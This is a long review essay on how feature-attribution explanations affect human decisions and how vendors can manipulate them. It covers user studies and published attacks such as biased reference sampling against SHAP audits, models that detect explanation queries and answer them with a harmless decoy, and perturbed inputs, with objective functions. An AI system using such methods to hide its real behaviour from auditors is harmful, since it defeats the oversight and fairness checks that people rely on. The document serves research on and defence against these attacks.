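*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) describes an older experiment that used explanations more like feature scores. Participants judged whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's answer. Some saw the four words that mattered most to the classifier highlighted, others saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlights. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, which made nine groups, with 286 valid participants in total.

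With the 76% classifier, people who saw random highlights gave an average trust score of 2.2, compared with 2.6 for people who saw faithful highlights and for those who saw none. They also felt that they understood the system less, rating their understanding at 2.9 out of 5 instead of 3.8. With the 97% classifier, average trust was 2.7 for both kinds of highlights. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to what a classifier is doing when it makes frequent mistakes. Participants had little trust in the 3% classifier, whatever they saw.

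Participants' ratings and behaviour may also not have matched with the 97% classifier. When it was wrong about a tweet that a participant had judged correctly, people who saw faithful highlights switched to the wrong answer 36% of the time, compared with 17% for people who saw random highlights. Each person had only about one such opportunity and each group had about 32 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural measure ambiguous.

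Other comparisons of real and meaningless explanations have also had conflicting results. According to the review by Shymanski and colleagues, Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations raised trust in a system recommending healthy choices as much as real ones did. Nourani and colleagues found that people's confidence differed between meaningful and meaningless heatmaps on images. People can see for themselves whether the highlighted part of an image or tweet is related to the answer.

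Li and Yin's toxic-text task is the most similar to judging tweets, and the only one in which participants trusted the model significantly less when they saw manipulated scores. People can easily question a bar that marks a harmless word as important. In the income and recidivism tasks, every feature could plausibly matter, so a bar of the wrong length is harder to notice.

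## What limits the influence of an explanation on a decision

People may not act on a chart even if they notice nothing wrong with it. In most experiments, honest explanations hardly change how accurate people's decisions are, yet Li and Yin's manipulated scores made decisions less fair. This could be because honest charts push people towards "yes" in some cases and "no" in others, so the effects cancel out on average, whereas an adversary can choose the direction of every push.

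### The average effect of honest explanations

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of yes-or-no decisions. Adding an explanation to an AI recommendation raised people's accuracy by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). For feature attributions, the gain was 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19). *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) found that accuracy among people who saw no explanation had a standard deviation of 8 to 11 percentage points, so a gain of 0.11 standard deviations would be about one percentage point.

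Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The gain was 0.28 in high-risk studies but only 0.05 in low-risk ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People given both a recommendation and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no AI help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the recommendation.

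Nguyen and colleagues asked 320 people to judge whether an AI model had labelled images correctly. Everyone saw the image, the label and the model's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, a feature attribution that shows which pixels mattered most. On everyday images, average accuracy was 72.4% without a heatmap and 72.6% or 73.9% with one, depending on the method. On dog breeds, which most people know less about, accuracy was 61.7% without a heatmap and 60.6% or 56.7% with one. Only the drop to 56.7% was significant.

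The model had mislabelled two-thirds of the images in Nguyen and colleagues' study, far more than it would in normal use. When they set aside the images they had altered to fool the model and weighted the rest by how often such images occur in practice, heatmaps raised accuracy on everyday images by up to four points. The effect of an explanation therefore also depends on the mix of cases.

An explanation's influence may also depend on whether people can learn how far to trust the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 74 studies, and *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed them. They compared people working with AI to the better of the two working alone. When people got explanations but no feedback on the correct answers, the combination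 did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they got both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the interval for this estimate includes zero.

None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Li and Yin gave feedback only on practice cases without AI help, so participants could not learn from it whether to trust the charts. Judges would also learn slowly, because it takes two years to find out whether a forecast of reoffending within two years was right.

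### How opposite pushes can cancel

Suppose people judge 100 defendants, including 20 Black and 20 white defendants whose cases are borderline. People say "will reoffend" about half of these 40 defendants, and half of each group do reoffend. A chart can raise or lower the chance of a "yes" by 20 percentage points in a borderline case but makes no difference in the other 60. Honest charts push people towards "yes" for half of each group and towards "no" for the other half, and they are right as often as they are wrong. The expected results for the borderline cases are:

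| Charts | "Yes" for 20 Black defendants | "Yes" for 20 white defendants | Correct answers out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Honest | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| All push towards "yes" | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Push towards "yes" for Black and "no" for white defendants | 14 | 6 | 20 |

A chart has the same influence on a decision whether its direction is honest or manipulated. Honest charts appear to have no effect because they shift answers in both directions and the shifts cancel out. When the direction depends on the defendant's race, the same shifts create a gap of eight answers between the groups. Accuracy stays the same even then, because the charts improve the answers for as many defendants as they worsen.

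If the honest charts pushed people towards the correct answer for 22 of the 40 defendants and the wrong one for 18, people would get 0.8 more answers right per 100 cases. That is close to the one-percentage-point gain estimated from Haag's results. The charts can therefore have a tiny average benefit even if an adversary could use them to change eight answers in every 100.

Accuracy can also hide a general increase in agreement with the AI, as in the earlier example of the 100 texts. The recidivism model was 62% accurate, so if people accepted both its right and wrong recommendations 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by only 6.2 − 3.8 = 2.4 points. According to Nguyen and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations in language tasks made people more likely to accept the AI's decision whether or not it was correct.

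More recent results also show that explanations can influence decisions in ways that average accuracy would miss. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations made people rely on the AI more, and much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, but overall accuracy barely changed. Explanations can also help people avoid an error. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* describes radiology tasks in which both the unaided readers and the AI were wrong, but people moved to the correct answer after seeing the explanation of the AI's wrong prediction.

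Nguyen and colleagues tested heatmaps, which are closer to feature scores. One heatmap highlighted the most noticeable object and did not depend on the AI model. People who saw it were about as accurate as those who saw no heatmap, but they tended to reject the model's labels more often than the other participants did.

None of this shows that honest charts push people as strongly as in the example. To find out, researchers could show each case to one group with the honest chart and to another with only the recommendation, then compare the answers case by case. With 50 people per group for each case, chance alone would give the differences a standard deviation of about 0.10 in borderline cases. If the charts also pushed answers by 0.20, up in some cases and down in others, the standard deviation would rise to about 0.22, even if the average difference stayed at zero. It should then also be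 possible to predict from each chart which way the answers move.

A third possibility is that honest charts have little effect in any direction and optimised ones work because their scores are unusual. The crude charts suggested earlier, which need no behaviour model, could test this if their bars were not longer than those in honest charts. If the crude charts changed people's decisions, their consistent direction would be enough to explain the effect. If only the optimised charts changed decisions, the effect would have to come from the particular scores that the search found.

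### Whether expertise protects people

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest relevant experiment with professionals. The researchers asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. The clinicians saw two cases without AI help, three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations with the predictions.

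The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a biased model whose explanations were heatmaps on chest X-rays. The model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which gave clinicians a reason to distrust the prediction.

| AI model | Change in accuracy with the prediction alone | Change with the prediction and heatmap |
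|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy of 73.0% without AI help, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the biased predictions alone. Adding heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have reversed more than half of the drop or made it slightly worse, but they very probably did not reverse all of it.

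In this experiment, expertise did not protect clinicians from wrong predictions, even when an accurate explanation revealed the problem. The experiment did not test whether a false explanation can mislead them. People who overlook a useful warning in a heatmap might also overlook a misleading one, which would limit an adversary who can change only the explanation.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing altered attributions. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for hospital patients, first alone, then with an AI model's recommended dose, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation used an extension of Shapley values that also scores pairs of features. Measured against an expert panel's doses, the clinicians' average error was 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the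 recommendation and 0.89 with the explanation added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

In ten cases, He and colleagues shuffled the scores among the features without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank or reversed, and the four junior clinicians were particularly susceptible. The results fit a finding cited in *AI Knows Best?* (2025) that non-experts rely too much on AI because they are less able to judge whether it is correct.

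But eight clinicians is a very small sample, and He and colleagues measured the benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so a clinician who sensibly became less confident after seeing a strange explanation could score lower. The shuffled explanations also were not designed to produce a particular decision, so the experiment measures the harm from shuffling, not how far an adversary could steer a clinician towards a chosen dose.

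The original explanations were not a fully faithful baseline either. He and colleagues had added constraints that made the scores agree with medical knowledge, which could conceal cases where the AI model did not agree with it. Doctors may have found these explanations helpful partly because they showed the reasons the doctors expected.

Knowing how explanation methods work is a different kind of expertise, and it showed no sign of helping in one small test. Nguyen and colleagues gave one type of heatmap to five researchers who were very familiar with such methods. The researchers averaged 68.0% accuracy on everyday images, compared with 72.6% for ordinary participants given the same type. Five people are too few to show that technical knowledge makes no difference.

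Nobody in these experiments saw optimised attributions, so any claim about whether experts resist them is an inference. A direct test would show the same manipulated charts to professionals and to people without their training. It would also need to check whether a behaviour model trained on one group could be used to find scores that influence the other.

### The recommendation stays the same

An adversary who controls only the chart cannot change what the AI recommends. In experiments that show people the recommendation and the explanation one after the other, the recommendation usually has the larger effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then changed to 48.8% when they saw an explanation. The reported test statistics imply that only about 27 people took part.

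The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result from 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI prediction and 88.5% accurate after the researchers added a heatmap, but the last increase was not significant. Both designs may understate the influence of explanations, because people who have already answered after seeing the recommendation may not want to change their answer.

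A chart has less influence when the recommendation is persuasive. In the logistic behaviour model from earlier, if the case and the recommendation give a 50% chance of a "yes", scores that lower $z$ by 0.8 reduce that chance to 31%. The same scores reduce an 88% chance only to 77%, and a 95% chance to about 90%. The adversary therefore has the most influence over borderline cases and over people who do not find the recommendation convincing.

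Li and Yin partly tested this limit. They made decisions less fair without changing the AI's recommendations, so keeping recommendations fixed does not fully protect people. However, the decision the adversary wanted matched the recommendation in some cases and opposed it in others. An explanation might strengthen agreement with the AI but be too weak to overturn its recommendation. Comparing the effect in the two sets of cases would show whether it can do both.

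### People may skip the explanation

Feature attributions cannot influence someone who does not look at them. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) showed explanations to two process engineers and a specialist in the ore-grinding machines that their software controls. The three experts consistently skipped the detailed attributions and went straight to the final recommendation. One, who had no background in SHAP, did not understand the section about what the values meant. This was informal feedback from three people, so it does not show how common such behaviour is.

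If only 40% of people read a chart and it changes the chance of a target decision by 20 points among them, the average effect is eight points. The average would be the same if everyone read the chart and it changed the chance by eight points. An adversary would need to know which is happening. If people don't read the chart, the adversary could make it larger or place it closer to the recommendation, but if they read it and remain unconvinced, the adversary would need different attribution scores.

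Response times indicate attention only roughly. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people took much longer to respond when shown the most persuasive kind of explanation. They may have thought harder about it, or it may have taken longer to read.

Attention is easier to measure well in the insulin system, because clinicians have to click a button to see the full explanation. Researchers could use the click logs to identify who opened it and compare their doses with those of clinicians who did not. But clinicians who choose to open an explanation may differ in other ways, so a causal test would have to randomize whether the explanation opens automatically.

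Li and Yin did not report whether participants looked at the charts, so the role of attention in their results is also an inference. The effects they measured are averages over everyone in each group, including anyone who ignored the charts, so the effect on people who did read them could be larger.

### High stakes, accountability and a second reviewer

Participants in Li and Yin's experiments could lose at most a $1 bonus by answering badly. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had professional experience, but no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Neither study varied the stakes, so neither shows how people would respond to manipulated attributions when a mistake has serious consequences.

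Higher stakes could make people check the case more carefully and rely less on the chart. They could also make people more reluctant to overrule the AI, especially if they expect blame when its recommendation turns out to be right. Similarly, a judge who has to justify a decision may look for evidence beyond the chart, or may use the longest bar as a ready-made reason. These are plausible guesses, and an experiment could test them by randomly requiring some participants to defend their decisions to another person.

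A second reviewer could block some wrong decisions, but the protection is weaker if both reviewers see the same manipulated chart. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of wrongly expecting a defendant to reoffend, and a manipulated chart raises this to 40%. If a prediction of reoffending requires both reviewers to agree and they judge independently, the chance of a wrong prediction is 9% with honest charts, 12% if only the first reviewer sees the manipulated chart, and 16% if both do. Two reviewers make fewer of these errors than one in every case, but showing both the manipulated chart increases their errors by 78%, compared with 33% for a single reviewer.

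Real reviewers are rarely this independent. Someone who knows the first decision may defer to it, and two people with similar training may find the same chart convincing. The Hospitalist reports that Jabbour and colleagues included a case with advice from a hypothetical colleague. But advising on a new case is different from reviewing a decision already made with a manipulated chart, so it is still an inference that a second reviewer would help against such charts.

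## Other ways to produce a misleading explanation

An adversary can mislead people without a behaviour model. A vendor can choose a flattering description of its AI model, prepare the data so that an awkward feature seems unimportant, train the model so that explanations don't show what it relies on, or make small changes to the case itself. Researchers demonstrated most of these methods between 2019 and 2022, usually assuming the target was an auditor checking whether a model relies on race, gender or age. They tested the effect on people only for flattering descriptions, and they asked about trust in a whole model, not about decisions on individual cases.

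### Leaving out the features people object to

Some explanations describe a whole model instead of one prediction. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) wrote such explanations as short lists of if-then rules for a model that helps judges decide on bail. One rule classes a defendant charged with a felony as risky if they have missed a court date and been arrested before.

One method adapts an existing program that searches for readable rule lists that reproduce the model's predictions. The adapted version removes every rule that mentions a prohibited feature, such as race, and scores a list higher for each feature it includes that readers expect to see, such as earlier jail terms. An adversary needs only the model's predictions for a set of cases and control over the description that reviewers receive.

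Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a rule list explaining a model can mislead readers even if its fidelity is perfect, assuming that readers judge the model by the features in the explanation. The proof uses two features that always have the same value. For example, suppose every Black defendant in a town lives in the east and every white defendant lives in the west. A model classifies defendants as risky if they are Black, and the explanation is "risky if the defendant lives in the east". This rule matches every prediction without mentioning race. If 3% of defendants lived in the other group's district, its fidelity would still be 97%.

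A second theorem covers such imperfect correlations. A misleading explanation exists for an untrustworthy model $B$ if

$$L(E,B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A \le \epsilon_+.$$

$L(E,B)$ is the share of predictions that the best unrestricted explanation gets wrong. $\epsilon_R$ is the share on which $B$ differs from the best model acceptable to readers, and $\epsilon_A$ is the fidelity lost by explaining that acceptable model with acceptable features only. $\epsilon_+$ is the largest error that readers tolerate. If the first three are 1%, 2% and 0.5%, the left side is 5.5%, so a reader who accepts 94% fidelity (6% error) can be misled.

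### How law students judged the bail model

To test this on people, Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions. They first asked the students which of 37 features a model should use. The students most clearly wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model that was 83% accurate but relied on race and gender and ignored the two features the students most wanted.

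They made this model a rule list too, so they could show it to some participants and find out whether people who knew how it worked would trust it. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model itself or one of three explanations, and asked each student whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
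|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Omitted | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Omitted | Omitted | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | Omitted | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the third explanation made people 9.8 times more likely to trust the model. The percentages fit 8 of 9 people in that group and 1 of 11 in the group that saw the model. (The group sizes that fit all four percentages add up to 40, one fewer than the reported total.) A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance alone (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.001). But the ratio is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 64. If one more person had trusted the model after seeing it, the ratio would have been 4.9.

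The second and third explanations are the fairest to compare because they have similar fidelity and both include the features people wanted. They differ mainly in whether race and gender appear, and participants also focused on those two features in their written reasons. However, the same students had already named the features a model should omit, which may have prompted them to look for race and gender.

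This experiment comes close to showing that someone can win trust in a bad model, but the students only stated a preference and faced no consequences from the model they approved. They did not judge any defendants, so the result does not show that a misleading rule list would change a bail decision. Six other students could explore different explanations of the model interactively, and only one trusted it, but that group is too small to show much.

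The high fidelity also limits what the third explanation conceals. A model that followed the explanation's rules would give the same answer as the distrusted model for 98.2% of defendants. The students were therefore misled about the model's reasons much more than about its decisions. That is a serious deception if the law forbids basing decisions on race. But someone worried about unequal outcomes would have almost as much reason to object to the explanation's rules as to the model.

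### Choosing between genuine explanations

A provider may be able to mislead people without building a special explanation, by choosing among genuine methods, which often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use feature attributions at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

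Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, contains records of defendants in Florida and is named after the commercial tool that scored their risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where each word is a feature. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words had the same rank in both explanations.

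Agreement on COMPAS was somewhat higher when Krishna and colleagues counted how many of the top five features two methods shared. Their version of the dataset has only seven features, so any two sets of five must share at least three. Randomly chosen sets would share 71% of their features on average, so moderate agreement on this measure means little.

In one study, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. In 68% of their answers, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. In 86% of responses about how they resolve such disagreements, they gave an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as using a favourite method, or had no solution. When the explanations disagreed and Kernel SHAP was one of the options, participants who had to pick an explanation chose it 67% of the time. This suggests that people can choose an explanation because they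 recognise the method's name, which would help a provider whose preferred explanation comes from SHAP. The study did not test whether people then made different decisions about defendants.

Besides changing the method or its settings, a provider can rerun a method that has a random component until it produces a suitable explanation, as Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou point out in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*. Suppose LIME ranks race among the top three features for an applicant in 80% of runs. A provider who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one explanation without race in the top three.

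The provider needs access only to the explanation program, and every explanation it returns is technically correct. Some programs make the selection even easier. DiCE, for example, lets the provider list which features the program may change to reverse a prediction. If a bank removes gender from the list, its explanations will never show that a different gender would have led to a loan. Goethals and colleagues illustrate the risk with scenarios and one applicant's explanations, but do not test it on people.

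Later work tried to reduce disagreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. This could make explanations less confusing, but it also weakens agreement as evidence. If a vendor trained the model so that two methods would agree, a reviewer cannot treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

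### Grouping the values of a feature

Explanations also depend on how someone prepares the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary choices such as replacing exact ages with age bands. It used US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 and whether they have public health insurance.

A small example shows why grouping works. Suppose a lender's model adds an amount for age and an amount for education to get an applicant's probability of approval. The amount for age is 0.20 for applicants aged 30, 0.60 for those aged 40 and 0.70 for those aged 60. These groups make up 10%, 60% and 30% of applicants, so the average amount for age is 0.59. Ann is 30, and her education lowers her probability by 0.15 compared with the average applicant. Her probability of approval is 0.05, and her SHAP scores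 are −0.39 for age and −0.15 for education.

The lender now puts everyone under 50 into one band and represents the band by its median age, 40. The explanation program therefore treats Ann as a 40-year-old:

| | Average prediction | Age score | Education score | Prediction explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact age | 0.59 | −0.39 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Age band | 0.63 | −0.03 | −0.15 | 0.45 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, both explanations support rejecting Ann, but in the second, education is the main reason. The lender's model hasn't changed and still gives Ann a probability of 0.05, mostly because of her age. The second explanation explains a prediction the model would make about someone else.

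Hwang and colleagues first grouped ages before training, so each version of the data produced a new model. For some people, age moved as many as 20 places in the importance ranking. The income data have only eight features, but the ranking is much longer because the program gives every category of a feature such as occupation its own column. When age had been the most important feature, it often dropped three to five places.

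They then tried a deliberate attack that changes only the data sent to the explanation program, not the model. A search procedure tested 300 sets of age bands to find the one that put age lowest in the importance ranking. The attack made age appear less important than it did with the unaltered data, and mostly less important than with bands of equal width, although the attack's advantage shrank as the number of bands grew.

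Hwang and colleagues required the explanations to keep a minimum fidelity, defined as the share of people for whom the scores still add up to the model's original decision. With two age bands, this share was 88.6% for income and 94.4% for health insurance. For one person, the requirement is essentially Li and Yin's consistency constraint, so it has the same weakness. Ann's new scores pass it because they still add up to a rejection. In the income task, about 11% of explanations failed even this lenient test, so an auditor who compared them with the model's decisions would notice a problem.

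Merging categories had a similar effect on race. In the insurance task, putting Black and white people into one category reduced the importance of race almost to zero, while 98% of explanations still matched the model's decision. An auditor might question a category called "white or Black" but probably wouldn't question age bands, because they are so common. Hwang and colleagues didn't test this, because their experiments involved no auditors or decision makers.

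To carry out this attack, a vendor must control how the data are prepared for the explanation program. Hwang and colleagues point out that an analyst could legitimately use grouping, while an auditor may prohibit the selective sampling used in an earlier attack.

### Choosing a convenient reference sample

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes that earlier attack. In its scenario, an auditor finds that a company's model favours one group, and the company replies that the gap comes from acceptable features. To check this, the auditor computes SHAP scores for the gap. Each feature's score is an average over many pairs of people, one from each group, and the scores add up to the difference between the groups' average model outputs.

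The company considers its data private, so it sends the auditor only a sample from each group. Using a sample may not look suspicious, because parts of the SHAP software also pick 100 rows at random from larger reference datasets. But the company chooses the reference sample so that the sensitive feature gets a small score.

Suppose race has a score of −0.20 when the program compares disadvantaged applicants with one half of the reference group, and zero when it compares them with the other half. A fair sample gives an average of −0.10. If the company takes 90% of its sample from the second half, the score shrinks to −0.02. An auditor who reruns SHAP on these data will get the same result.

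The auditor also knows the model's outputs for everyone in both groups, and can check whether the outputs in the sample have a similar distribution. The company therefore gives each possible reference person $j$ a weight $\omega_j$, which sets how likely that person is to enter the sample, and chooses the weights by solving

$$\min_{\omega}\; s\sum_j \omega_j \phi_j + \lambda\, W(\mathcal{B}, \mathcal{B}_\omega).$$

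Here $\phi_j$ is the sensitive feature's average score when $j$ is the reference, and $s$ is the sign of its overall score, so the first term shrinks the score whether it is positive or negative. $W$ measures how far the model's outputs in the weighted group $\mathcal{B}_\omega$ differ from those in the full group $\mathcal{B}$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the sample harder to detect but leaves the company less freedom.

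In 46 attacks on models trained on four datasets, the median reduction in the sensitive feature's score was about 90% for COMPAS and for a Portuguese bank's customer records. It was about 50% for an income dataset and for crime data on US communities. The auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect the selection. An older attack by Baniecki and Biecek, which altered the reference data themselves, was less successful, and the tests systematically detected it.

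However, the auditor's failure is partly built into the method. Before sending anything, the company runs the auditor's tests on 100 trial samples for each set of weights and discards weights that the tests catch too often. In one example, Laberge and colleagues set the limit at 10%, while the tests wrongly flag up to 5% of fair samples. The results show that a company can beat tests it knows in advance when it also controls the sample, but not that it could beat a test it had not anticipated. No human auditor took part in the study.

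### Training a model to hide what it uses

Someone who controls the model can exploit the way LIME and SHAP query it. Older people usually have longer criminal records because they have had more time to commit offences. To separate the effects of age and criminal record, an explanation program must change one without the other, so it has to test combinations that rarely or never occur. SHAP may give a 19-year-old the record of a 50-year-old. Some versions of LIME add random noise to every number, which can produce a defendant with 1.4 earlier offences.

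A model's answers about such people have no effect on its accuracy, because nobody like them ever comes to court. But they largely determine the explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a program can easily tell altered profiles from real ones, and built a model that treats them differently:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case,} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

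In the COMPAS experiment, $f$ is a deliberately racist model that predicts high risk for every Black defendant and low risk for everyone else. The harmless model $\psi$ uses only a decoy, an invented feature unrelated to race. To choose between the two models, Slack and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish real profiles from altered copies they had made. The combined model discriminates by race when given real profiles, but mostly uses the decoy when LIME or SHAP gives it altered ones.

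For one defendant, LIME's score for race went from −0.42 to zero, and the decoy's from zero to 0.42. Slack and colleagues tested the attack on cases they had not used for training. The first two columns of results give the share of these cases in which the attack moved the sensitive feature out of first place.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME | SHAP | Decisions unchanged by the SHAP attack |
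|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The attack on LIME left every decision unchanged. The attack on SHAP changed some decisions, because the random forest sometimes misclassified real cases as altered ones and passed them to the harmless model. In COMPAS, this changed 9% of decisions, so the adversary had to give up a little of the discrimination to hide the rest.

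SHAP was also harder to fool with two decoys. Slack and colleagues designed a second harmless model that predicts "high risk" when exactly one of two decoys is present. With this model, the attack removed race from first place for only 67% of COMPAS defendants. SHAP's scores have a fixed total, so when two decoys share most of it, each gets a smaller score and race is more likely to rank first.

An invented feature at the top of every explanation should make a human reviewer curious. The German credit result is more worrying because the decoy was a real feature, the size of loan payments relative to income, which a reviewer would expect to see in a credit decision. But Slack and colleagues measured only feature rankings and did not test the explanations on reviewers.

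The adversary also has to know which explanation method the reviewer will use. A model designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and one designed for SHAP had mixed success against LIME. But the COMPAS attack worked just as well when Slack and colleagues kept the same method and changed its settings (the width that LIME uses to weight its altered copies, or the number of reference profiles that SHAP uses).

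In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues found a way to fool several explanation methods at once. They continued training an already trained neural network with a penalty on the gradient of its error with respect to the sensitive feature, which measures how much a tiny change in that feature affects the error. The penalty makes the network insensitive to tiny changes in gender, but in practice gender switches from one value to another. If 0 means female and 1 means male, a network's output could be nearly flat around both values and rise steeply between them. For the function $1/(1+e^{-20(x-0.5)})$, the slope at 0 and 1 is only about 0.001, yet switching from 0 to 1 changes the output from almost 0 to almost 1.

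This example would fool a method that looks only at the slope. A method that compares the outputs at 0 and 1 should detect the difference, so it is more surprising that the penalty also reduced the sensitive feature's importance in LIME and in an approximation of SHAP. For thousands of people in an income dataset, gender no longer appeared at the top of the importance ranking. The altered networks were about as accurate as the originals, and more accurate than networks trained without useful information about the sensitive feature, which suggests that the altered networks still relied on it. Dimanov and colleagues didn't test the explanations on people either.

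In 2021, Slack and colleagues extended this kind of attack to explanations that tell people how to reverse a decision. They trained a network for which the required changes seemed about as large for a protected group (35.7 on their scale) as for everyone else (35.3). Adding a small, secret adjustment to cases outside the protected group reduced the required change for those cases to 1.8. An auditor who checked unadjusted cases would find equal treatment, while the vendor could offer favoured applicants a much easier route to approval. With three other algorithms for finding such changes, the adjustment reduced the required change by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5. *SHLIME* (2025) uses the original attack's COMPAS results as a reference point in an attempt to defend LIME and SHAP.

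### Changing the input

The remaining approach changes the input and leaves both the model and the explanation program alone. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to photographs so that the explanations matched targets they had chosen. They made a network's explanation for a picture of a dog resemble its explanation for a picture of a cat, although the network still recognised the dog.

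Let $g(x)$ be the network's output for image $x$, and $h(x)$ the explanation, which gives every pixel a score. To find an altered image $x_{\text{adv}}$ with the target explanation $h^t$, a program minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2.$$

The first term brings the explanation closer to the target, and the second, weighted by $\gamma$, keeps the output close to the original. The program starts from the original image and takes a few thousand small gradient descent steps, the same type of search Li and Yin used for their scores.

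The simplest of the six explanation methods they attacked uses the gradient of the output, scoring each pixel by the rate at which the output changes with that pixel. To improve the altered image, the program must calculate how this gradient changes, which requires a second derivative. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which return zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. The graph of such a network's output consists of many flat pieces joined at sharp edges. The gradient is constant on each piece, so the second derivative is zero and the program can't use it to work out how to change the image.

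Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU during the search with a smooth curve called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta x}\bigr).$$

With $\beta = 10$, this differs from ReLU by 0.07 at zero and by less than 0.00001 at one, but it bends gradually and has a useful second derivative everywhere. After the search, they tested the altered images on the original ReLU network.

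In tests on 100 randomly selected images for each method, the altered explanations closely resembled their targets. The network classified every image as before, and its output typically changed by only about 0.001. Similar attacks worked on three other networks and a second set of images.

### Why curvature matters

Inputs that produce the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. An attacker who wants to keep the output constant must move along this surface. If the surface is nearly flat, the gradient hardly turns, so the explanation stays almost the same. If it curves sharply, a short move can turn the gradient in a completely different direction. On a circle with a radius of 10, moving 0.1 along the edge turns the perpendicular by about 0.6 degrees, but on a circle with a radius of 0.1 it turns by about 57 degrees.

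For a network with softplus units, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d_g(p, p_0),$$

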